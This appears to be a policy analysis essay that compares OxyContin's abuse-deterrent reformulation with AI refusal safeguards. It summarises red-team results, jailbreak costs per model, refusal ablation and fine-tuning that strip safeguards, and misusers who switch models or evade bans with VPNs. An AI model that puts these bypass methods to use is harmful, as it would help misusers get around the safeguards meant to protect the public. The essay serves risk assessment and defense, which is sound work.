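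Relative to people who had misused only other painkillers, the odds of misusing any painkiller fell by 21% among people who had misused OxyContin. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, the odds of starting heroin in the past year rose by about 12% in the OxyContin group and about 165% in the comparison group, so the OxyContin group's odds fell by 58% only in relative terms.

The unadjusted percentages make it clearer what happened.

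| Past-year heroin use | Had misused OxyContin | Had misused only other painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| Used heroin, 2005–2010 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Used heroin, 2011–2014 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Started heroin, 2005–2010 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Started heroin, 2011–2014 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Wolff and colleagues found no effect on heroin use because it grew by a similar proportion in both groups. But the number of heroin users rose by 18 for every 1,000 former OxyContin misusers and by only 2 for every 1,000 people in the other group. Deaths depend on the number of people using heroin, so measuring change as a ratio may explain part of the conflict between this finding and the state comparisons.

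The tablet may not have caused the larger increase, because a national heroin boom that raised everyone's risk by the same proportion would also add the most users to the group already at highest risk. That explanation fits the state data less well, because high-misuse and low-misuse states had almost the same heroin death rates before 2010 and diverged only afterward.

The reformulation may also have affected the comparison group. If Powell and Pacula are right that it enlarged the heroin market, heroin would have become easier to get even for people who had never used OxyContin, and Wolff and colleagues would be subtracting part of the harm they were trying to measure. The survey also excludes people who are homeless or in institutions, and it misses anyone who has died. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that it probably undercounts heroin use.

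### Arrests, crime and child maltreatment

The reformulation may have increased drug arrests and car thefts as well as overdoses. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, compared states from 2001 to 2019. For each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, they estimated 116 more drug arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015, compared with an average of 477 before the reformulation. They found no clear change in car thefts at first, but estimated 156 more per 100,000 people by 2019.

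Neither result is very strong. The arrest estimates only just reach the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance once the model allows for earlier trends, and they fall short of it after 2015. Arrests also depend on how hard the police are looking. Zhao and Sun tested the car theft result by pretending that the reformulation had happened in 2006, when there should have been no effect. Their estimate for the fifth year after that false date was 146 extra car thefts per 100,000, twice the 73 they found five years after the real one. The false estimate was too imprecise to count as an effect, but that imprecision also means the test does little to rule out other causes.

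Zhao and Sun found no effect on burglary, larceny or overall property crime after allowing for earlier trends. They also found no effect on child maltreatment or food pantry use, but point out that general figures for child maltreatment could hide a change among families affected by drugs.

### Why the results differ

The availability of heroin is probably a large part of the answer. Evans and colleagues had already found that combined opioid deaths fell below trend in states with little heroin but not where it was plentiful. For *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022) interviewed 148 people who used opioids in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin. Of the 134 who had begun with prescription opioids, 111 later moved to heroin or fentanyl. All 10 in urban Kentucky did, but only 9 of 20 in rural Kentucky. They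 suggest that heroin may have been harder to find in rural areas, although interviewees there said it was easy to get. Many interviewees also blamed doctors' growing reluctance to prescribe, which made pills scarce and expensive on the street, so the new tablet was only one of several pressures. Heroin supply might also explain the milder Australian results, but testing this would require comparing prices and availability in the two countries.

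The studies also cover very different people. People who regularly tamper with pills, patients with prescriptions and adults who misused a painkiller once have different reasons to want a drug and different ways of replacing it. A household survey can include someone who tried OxyContin once. State death records count everyone who died, including people killed by contaminated cocaine, but they can't show which drugs those people used in 2009.

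The outcome researchers chose to measure matters as much. Tampering with the reformulated drug fell in both Australia and the United States, so studies of the product itself tend to look encouraging. FDA's advisers likewise accepted that snorting and injecting had fallen, but not that abuse or overdoses had.

Length of follow-up may be the most important difference between the studies. Schaffer and colleagues followed patients for eight months, and the survey data used by Wolff and colleagues stop in 2014, just as fentanyl was becoming widespread. Powell and Pacula's estimate of the national effect was nearly seven times as large in 2017 as in 2013. If they had stopped in 2013, they would have reported a modest increase in deaths that was hard to distinguish from no change. But each extra year of follow-up also brings more events that could have raised deaths for other reasons. The studies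 least open to that objection ended too early to include most of the fentanyl deaths.

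## How hard it is to get past an AI refusal layer

Researchers studying OxyContin could ask misusers whether they had got past the new tablet, but most of the evidence on AI models comes from hired or volunteer testers. It can therefore show how much work a jailbreak takes, but not how many misusers manage one. The results vary widely between models. In July 2026 a cheap automated search found reliable jailbreaks for one leading model at about $58 each and found none for two others. Government experts with more time and better access have broken every model they have tested.

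### What government experts could break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the leading AI companies to test their safeguards, with its own staff acting as the attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In every system they tested, the staff found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

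Getting past the safeguards now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

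These experts also had help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI gave the AISI team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the team read its safety monitors' reasoning and run tests with some protections switched off. If the seven-hour test involved similar access, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer.

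The time it takes to jailbreak a model depends as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called hours of effort "a pretty rough metric", but a thirtyfold difference within one model is too large to dismiss.

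Companies have put more work into safeguards for biology, often adding biology-only filters. AISI suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may also be easier to guard, since a strict filter there annoys fewer customers. More capable models do not necessarily resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance.

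Safeguards against hacking may since have caught up at some companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May, reports that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The article gives no criterion for success, so the six hours are not strictly comparable with the earlier biology results.

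### Anthropic's bounty tests

Anthropic has tested its filters by paying people to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how participants looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI graders checked each answer against a list of details that would make it useful. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

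Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's earlier filters, which judged requests and answers separately. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to a filter that read both together. The rate fell by about half, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time.

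More encouragingly, the newer filter took longer to beat. Four methods beat the earlier filters on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours per method. Only one method beat the newer filter on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

Anthropic then built a version that uses less computing power by sending only suspicious exchanges to its stronger filter. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort, according to a footnote in the paper. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of work on the final version, which adds a check on the model's internal calculations. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find but, given the previous version's failure, weak evidence that none exist. In February 2026, a month after the paper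 came out, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

### How far a cheap attack gets

Most misusers are not AISI experts, so it also matters what someone with little skill can do. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four leading models. They collected known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

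| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert combinations worked on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, puts the cost of a Grok jailbreak for hacking alone at $24. Even so, Grok's maker had managed to protect biology. Experts found 10 universal biology jailbreaks in the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none in Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other areas.

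The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the work of building it. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. If 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Skilled attackers do adapt, so this exclusion may explain why OpenAI's models did so well in the test even though AISI had broken one in about six hours that spring. The test shows that two companies can stop low-effort, ready-made attacks, and that the other two could do much better with defences their competitors already use.

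### The model without its filters

Companies also test how well a model refuses when its filters are off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing Astra on prompts that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. This was to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise particular attacks.

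OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of its hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, which the attacking models wrote to beat older models, so the figures don't estimate how often real users succeed.

A refusal rate of 91.5% also overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts and a 90% chance within 26. Real attempts are not independent, and in ordinary use an attacker would still have to get past the filters. But because persistence matters, OpenAI also runs a test over a series of attempts, in which a single harmful answer counts as a failure.

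### What a jailbreak costs a misuser

Trying to break a safeguard takes time and money, and it also creates a record. In the bounty tests on Anthropic's cheaper two-stage system, participants together sent about 114,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found. A misuser who sent even a small fraction of that many from one account would give the company plenty of chances to notice. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, so failed attempts can make later ones harder.

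The test results mostly leave out the risk of being banned or reported to the police. OpenAI switched off some enforcement for AISI, and a hired tester has little to fear from either. A real misuser might give up sooner, work more slowly, or spend time and money on new accounts. The published hours probably understate how hard the task is for anyone who is afraid of being caught, but we do not know by how much.

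A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, a loss that some researchers call the jailbreak tax. Anthropic's two test jailbreaks cut its model's GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four possible answers, so the first jailbreak removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about 85%.

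This loss would matter most to someone who needs many correct answers and can't check them. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row, and each is as likely to be right as a GPQA answer. The chance of getting all ten falls from about 5% without a jailbreak to under 0.1% with one that lowers accuracy to 49%. A hacker is in a better position than a would-be poisoner, because the hacker can run code to see whether it works and ask again if it doesn't.

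AISI's jailbreaks, by contrast, gave answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. The results probably differ because cruder jailbreaks damage the answers and good ones mostly don't. In the rule for total harm, *k* (the harm done by each continuing misuser) could then be well below 1 for amateurs and close to 1 for experts. An average across all misusers would then understate *k* for experts, who matter most.

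None of these tests measures *c*, the share of misusers who continue with the same model. A seven-hour barrier stops someone willing to spend one hour but not someone willing to spend a month, so to estimate *c* from hours, we need to know how patient misusers are.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to take that step with a calculation for a hypothetical company whose model might help a novice cause large-scale harm.

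1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers try to get the requests answered, and the company records how long they spend on getting past the safeguards.
2. The company adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban its testers, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.
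3. From these results the company estimates E(r), the total extra time needed to get *r* requests answered.
4. Experts estimate p_pre(t), a novice's chance of success after spending time *t* with an unguarded model. If the novice would make Q requests per week, *r* requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards. The safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

5. The company works out the expected harm per year, R, from the number of attempts per year, *a*, the damage done by each success, D, and the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, f_T(t):

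**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt**

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who stop at different times.

6. The company calculates R with the guarded model and again for a world without the model, using p_none(t), the chance of success without it. The difference is the *uplift*, the risk that the guarded model adds:

**U = R_post − R_none**

The company can release the model if U is below a limit chosen in advance. Only some of the inputs come from measurement.

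| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time to get past the safeguards, E(r) | Tests, plus extrapolation and expert adjustments |
| Requests per week, Q | Expert estimate, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model, p_pre | Expert estimate, informed by the same tests |
| Chance of success without the model, p_none | Expert judgement |
| Time that novices are willing to spend, f_T | Expert judgement |
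| Attempts per year, *a* | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement |

An invented example shows how much the guesses matter. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year. A novice needs 10 weeks with an unguarded model, 20 weeks with a guarded one, or 30 weeks with no model. Anyone who lasts the required time has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. Suppose also that experts think 50% of novices would last 10 weeks, 10% would last 20, and 2% would last 30.

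The expected number of successes per year is then 0.5 with the unguarded model (10 × 0.5 × 0.1), 0.1 with the guarded one and 0.02 with no model. The unguarded model adds 0.48 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.08, so the safeguards remove about 83% of the added risk.

If the experts were wrong about patience and 30% of novices would keep trying for 20 weeks, the guarded model would add 0.28 successes a year and the safeguards would remove only 42% of the added risk, even though the testers' results would be the same. A company could spend thousands of hours measuring E(r) and still misjudge the risk badly, because nobody knows how long people who want to build a weapon keep trying.

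Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. To err on the side of caution, they require testers to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for. But a company that always assumes the worst may restrict a model that poses little danger. The method works best when an attempt takes weeks and many requests, and they consider it hard to apply where a few answers are enough. It therefore suits attempts to build a biological weapon better than quick cyberattacks.

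### When someone publishes a jailbreak

Testers spend most of their hours finding a jailbreak. Someone who copies a published one may need almost no time, as long as it still works. An expert jailbroke the first of AISI's two models in 10 minutes by reusing a public method.

Except with open-weight models, companies can fix a known jailbreak for all their users at once, which Purdue could not do for tablets it had already sold. Timm and colleagues expected that exact copies of widely shared prompts would often fail because companies had already blocked them, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. A published jailbreak therefore helps people with no skill only until it is fixed, but it still gives skilled people a head start on the next one.

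How much harm a new jailbreak does depends on how quickly the developer fixes it. AISI points out in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, that new methods will emerge after a model's release and more people will try to use them. The hypothetical company in the safety case therefore retrains its safeguards on known jailbreaks every 24 hours, pays people who report new ones, and buys others on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice.

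Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the company's limit, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. The company allows one month to respond, so it would have time to fix the problem or restrict access. But they assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people make an attempt. News of an easy method could attract people who would never have searched for one, which would shorten the safe period.

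The best-documented real-world repair of a refusal layer was for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9, 2026, and Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the model's return on July 1.

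By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order, which is within the safety case's one-month limit but much slower than its daily retraining. This is only one case, though, and nobody could use the method during the suspension. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock and retests old ones, and Anthropic is setting up similar monitoring. Neither company's announcement gives a typical repair time.

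Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but comparing the bypass with what people could already do is the right test of marginal risk.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The first two criteria relate mainly to *k*, and the last two to *c*. The scale would at least let outsiders distinguish a jailbreak that helps with one routine task from one that helps across a whole field.

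### Legitimate requests that get blocked

The new filter for Fable 5 also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that a small filter failure lets through a harmless request instead of a dangerous one. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

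The safeguards affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users got a weaker answer instead of none. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give approved researchers separate access.

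Better filters can make a safeguard stronger while blocking fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic's first generation of these filters refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the system that survived 1,700 hours of testing refused 0.05%. But a company that needs protection quickly can block a whole subject faster than it can learn to tell good requests from bad ones. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, including some unrelated to security.

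Even a low rate of wrongful refusals makes it harder to punish misusers. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags every dangerous request along with 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 50 harmless requests for every dangerous one. A company that banned people after a single flag would mostly be banning innocent customers, so it has to wait for a pattern of flags, and a patient misuser gets several attempts before losing an account.

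## What blocked AI misusers can turn to, and whether they do

A misuser who gives up on a well-guarded model can download an open-weight one, try a company with weaker safeguards, pay a criminal for access, or go back to search engines and human help. For many tasks, at least one of these is good enough. Published cases show some misusers working with several models or carrying on without the one that refused them, but they don't show how many blocked people do either.

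### The main substitutes

Open-weight models are the substitute that worries governments most, and a misuser may not need to strip out their refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes British government tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers overcame its refusals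 by asking again a few times.

These models are also cheap. By AISI's estimate, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for using each model through its developer, who can keep records. Running a model privately avoids those records, but the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Most people would have to rent data-centre chips, and the rental company would then have a record of them as customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance within a year. A misuser who wants full privacy on cheap equipment may therefore have to accept a model up to a year behind the best.

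A commercial model with weaker safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, needs no equipment and may be nearly as capable as the best available. However, the misuser has to open an account and pay, and the company can review a log of every request. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. Gomes cites a 2024 paper in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

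Criminals can rent out an open-weight model altered for crime, or resell access to a commercial model together with a working jailbreak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Either service can't do much more than the model it runs on, and a resold commercial model stops working when the company closes the accounts or fixes the jailbreak. Buyers avoid the technical work but have to trust a criminal with their money and their requests.

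Blocked misusers can sometimes get what they need by older means. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a Russian-speaking malware developer and had found no evidence that its models gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources. For a task like that, a refusal mostly slows the misuser down. A misuser could also hire an expert, who can do what a novice can't but may cheat the client or go to the police. AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour. The run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, but the model stalled after about step 11.

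| Substitute | Capability | Cost | Who could trace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, refusals removed | Months behind the best closed models, or up to a year on home equipment | Low per task, plus hardware or rental | Nobody if run at home; the rental or hosting company otherwise |
| Commercial model with weaker safeguards | Can be near the best | Ordinary fees, plus any jailbreak | The company |
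| Criminal service | Limited by the model underneath | The seller's price | The seller, and the company if the model is commercial |
| Search engines and ordinary software | Public knowledge; the user does the work | Little or nothing | The search company |
| Hired expert | Can exceed what a novice could do with AI | High | The expert |

### What removing the refusals does

Testing the released version of an open-weight model reveals little about what a misuser could get from an altered copy. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between released and altered versions in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

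They removed the safeguards in two ways. The first was fine-tuning. They trained on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, to imitate someone who wants the refusals gone. Separately, they trained on harmless examples, because earlier researchers had found that even innocent fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. The second, refusal ablation, needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern associated with refusing, then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce it.

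Dombrowski and colleagues then took two measurements. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that would be useful for weapons or hacking, though the questions themselves are harmless. They multiplied the two:

**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate**

The *safety gap* is the difference in this product between the altered model and the original.

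Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the refusals had been hiding the models' knowledge without reducing it. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying accuracy by 95% compliance would give an effective dangerous capability of about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the originals.

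Size has a larger effect than it appears from those two numbers, because guessing alone would score 25%. The smallest model got 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the largest got 80%. The gap widened with size in both families.

With their refusals intact, however, the large models mostly looked as safe as the small ones. One exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied much more often than the others. A developer who tests models only with their refusals intact would miss nearly all of the added risk from a bigger model.

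Altering a model can also reduce the quality of its answers less than a crude jailbreak does. Fine-tuning lowered the ratings of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses for larger models. Refusal ablation barely changed the ratings.

The product of accuracy and compliance is only a rough measure of real danger. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the accuracy test. A model that scores 85% on multiple choice may also be poor at guiding someone through months of laboratory work. The models date from 2024, and neither family had safeguards designed to survive tampering, so the exact size of the gap may not hold for other models. The general result, that refusals are easy to remove and the knowledge remains, fits what AISI and CAISI found with newer models.

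### How far open-weight models trail

An altered open-weight model's underlying ability limits how good a substitute it can be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

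The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Earlier releases that Raschka lists started between 71 and 130 days behind, with no obvious trend. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other general measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average of four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer lag may better indicate how a model handles a misuser's own problem.

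AISI tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and about as well on the long attacks as one released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the lag seems to have narrowed. Three months later, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened again. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

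| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Range across abilities | 3–12 months |

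A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in ability it has ever recorded in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that open-weight models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

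AISI also warns against applying its results to other fields. The lag for biological weapons could be shorter or longer, and developers can influence it by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. According to *Open Technical Problems*, filtering substantially reduced some models' knowledge of the subject but didn't work in one test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

### What a delay is worth

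A safeguard on the leading model only delays misusers who can wait, because an open-weight model will offer the withheld capabilities some months later. Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads this warning as an admission that nobody can reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning people, and agrees.

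But a delay can reduce harm even if everyone eventually gets the same ability. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Some misusers also have a deadline. Someone who wants to disrupt an election next month can't wait half a year for a better model.

The value of the delay also depends on how fast the potential for harm is growing. Suppose every blocked misuser moves to an open-weight model that trails by L months, and that the harm misusers could do with the best available model doubles every D months. At any moment they can do only as much harm as the best model of L months ago allowed. Compared with leaving the leading model unguarded, the safeguard then reduces harm by this share:

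**reduction = 1 − 2^(−L/D)**

If potential harm doubles every year, a three-month lag cuts it by 16% and a lag of six and a half months cuts it by 31%. If it doubles every six months, the same lags cut it by 29% and 53%. So a short lag cuts potential harm more when AI is improving quickly, as long as each new leading model has safeguards too. If potential harm stops growing, the open-weight models catch up and the reduction falls to zero.

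This calculation leaves out people who quit and anything defenders do with the extra time, both of which would make the safeguard more valuable. It also leaves out the loss of monitoring when people move to private models, which would make the safeguard less valuable. In the rule for total harm, *r* for a particular guarded model rises as open-weight models improve, and could exceed 1 once the loss of monitoring is counted.

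Defenders can also waste the time by finding flaws early but taking weeks to deliver the fixes, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, for six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users' computers, so the attacks would have worked on anyone still waiting for the update.

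The Firefox result also shows that a misuser needs only a model that is good enough for the task. Safeguards on the leading model can therefore delay a misuser only if the task is still beyond today's open-weight models.

The length of the delay depends partly on a few companies' decisions. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. A developer has this choice only before release, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

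### What refused and banned misusers did

People don't always use an available substitute, as Canada's experience with crushable generic oxycodone suggests. For AI, the best evidence on how misusers behave comes from companies' threat reports on accounts they have banned. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in under two years.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a refusal that failed to stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort that used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models,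 especially Chinese ones.

OpenAI's summary doesn't establish that the campaign against the prime minister used an open-weight model, so we can't count this as a switch to one. The organisation had hundreds of staff, who could have planned the campaign themselves. The user also kept using ChatGPT for editing, and so didn't fully switch away from it. The case shows that a refusal may do little to stop an organisation with plenty of other resources.

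In another case, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI presents this as a striking example of hopping between models. It is good evidence that the actor used both companies' products, but the order in which the operations were caught doesn't prove that the ban made the actor switch. The actor may have been using both all along.

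Using several models at once seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes groups, apparently from China, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American company. By October 2025, OpenAI was seeing more of this. A group that already uses two models can shift work from one to the other as soon as it meets a refusal, without finding or learning anything new. Similarly, Opana ER may have appealed to OxyContin users because it was the easiest drug to switch to.

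Some cases show that misusers were interested in a substitute, but not that they switched to it. The users of one set of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT how to automate phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal information) with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went on to automate it or, if they did, which model they used.

Other banned users came back to the same product. OpenAI classified "Stop News", a probably Russian influence operation, as a repeat offender. When the operation returned, it used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models, so it kept misusing ChatGPT and probably used substitutes too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, when OpenAI banned a scam network in Cambodia in 2026, it also blocked new registrations, a precaution that makes sense only if banned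 users are likely to try again.

Some misusers take extra steps to use a guarded model even though unguarded ones are free. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably from China, that had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The users wanted information about Americans and help with emails that looked like attempts to win their targets' trust. Chinese open-weight models could have drafted such emails. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that Russian users had also hidden behind VPNs. Perhaps these users found ChatGPT better or easier to use, or didn't expect to be caught.

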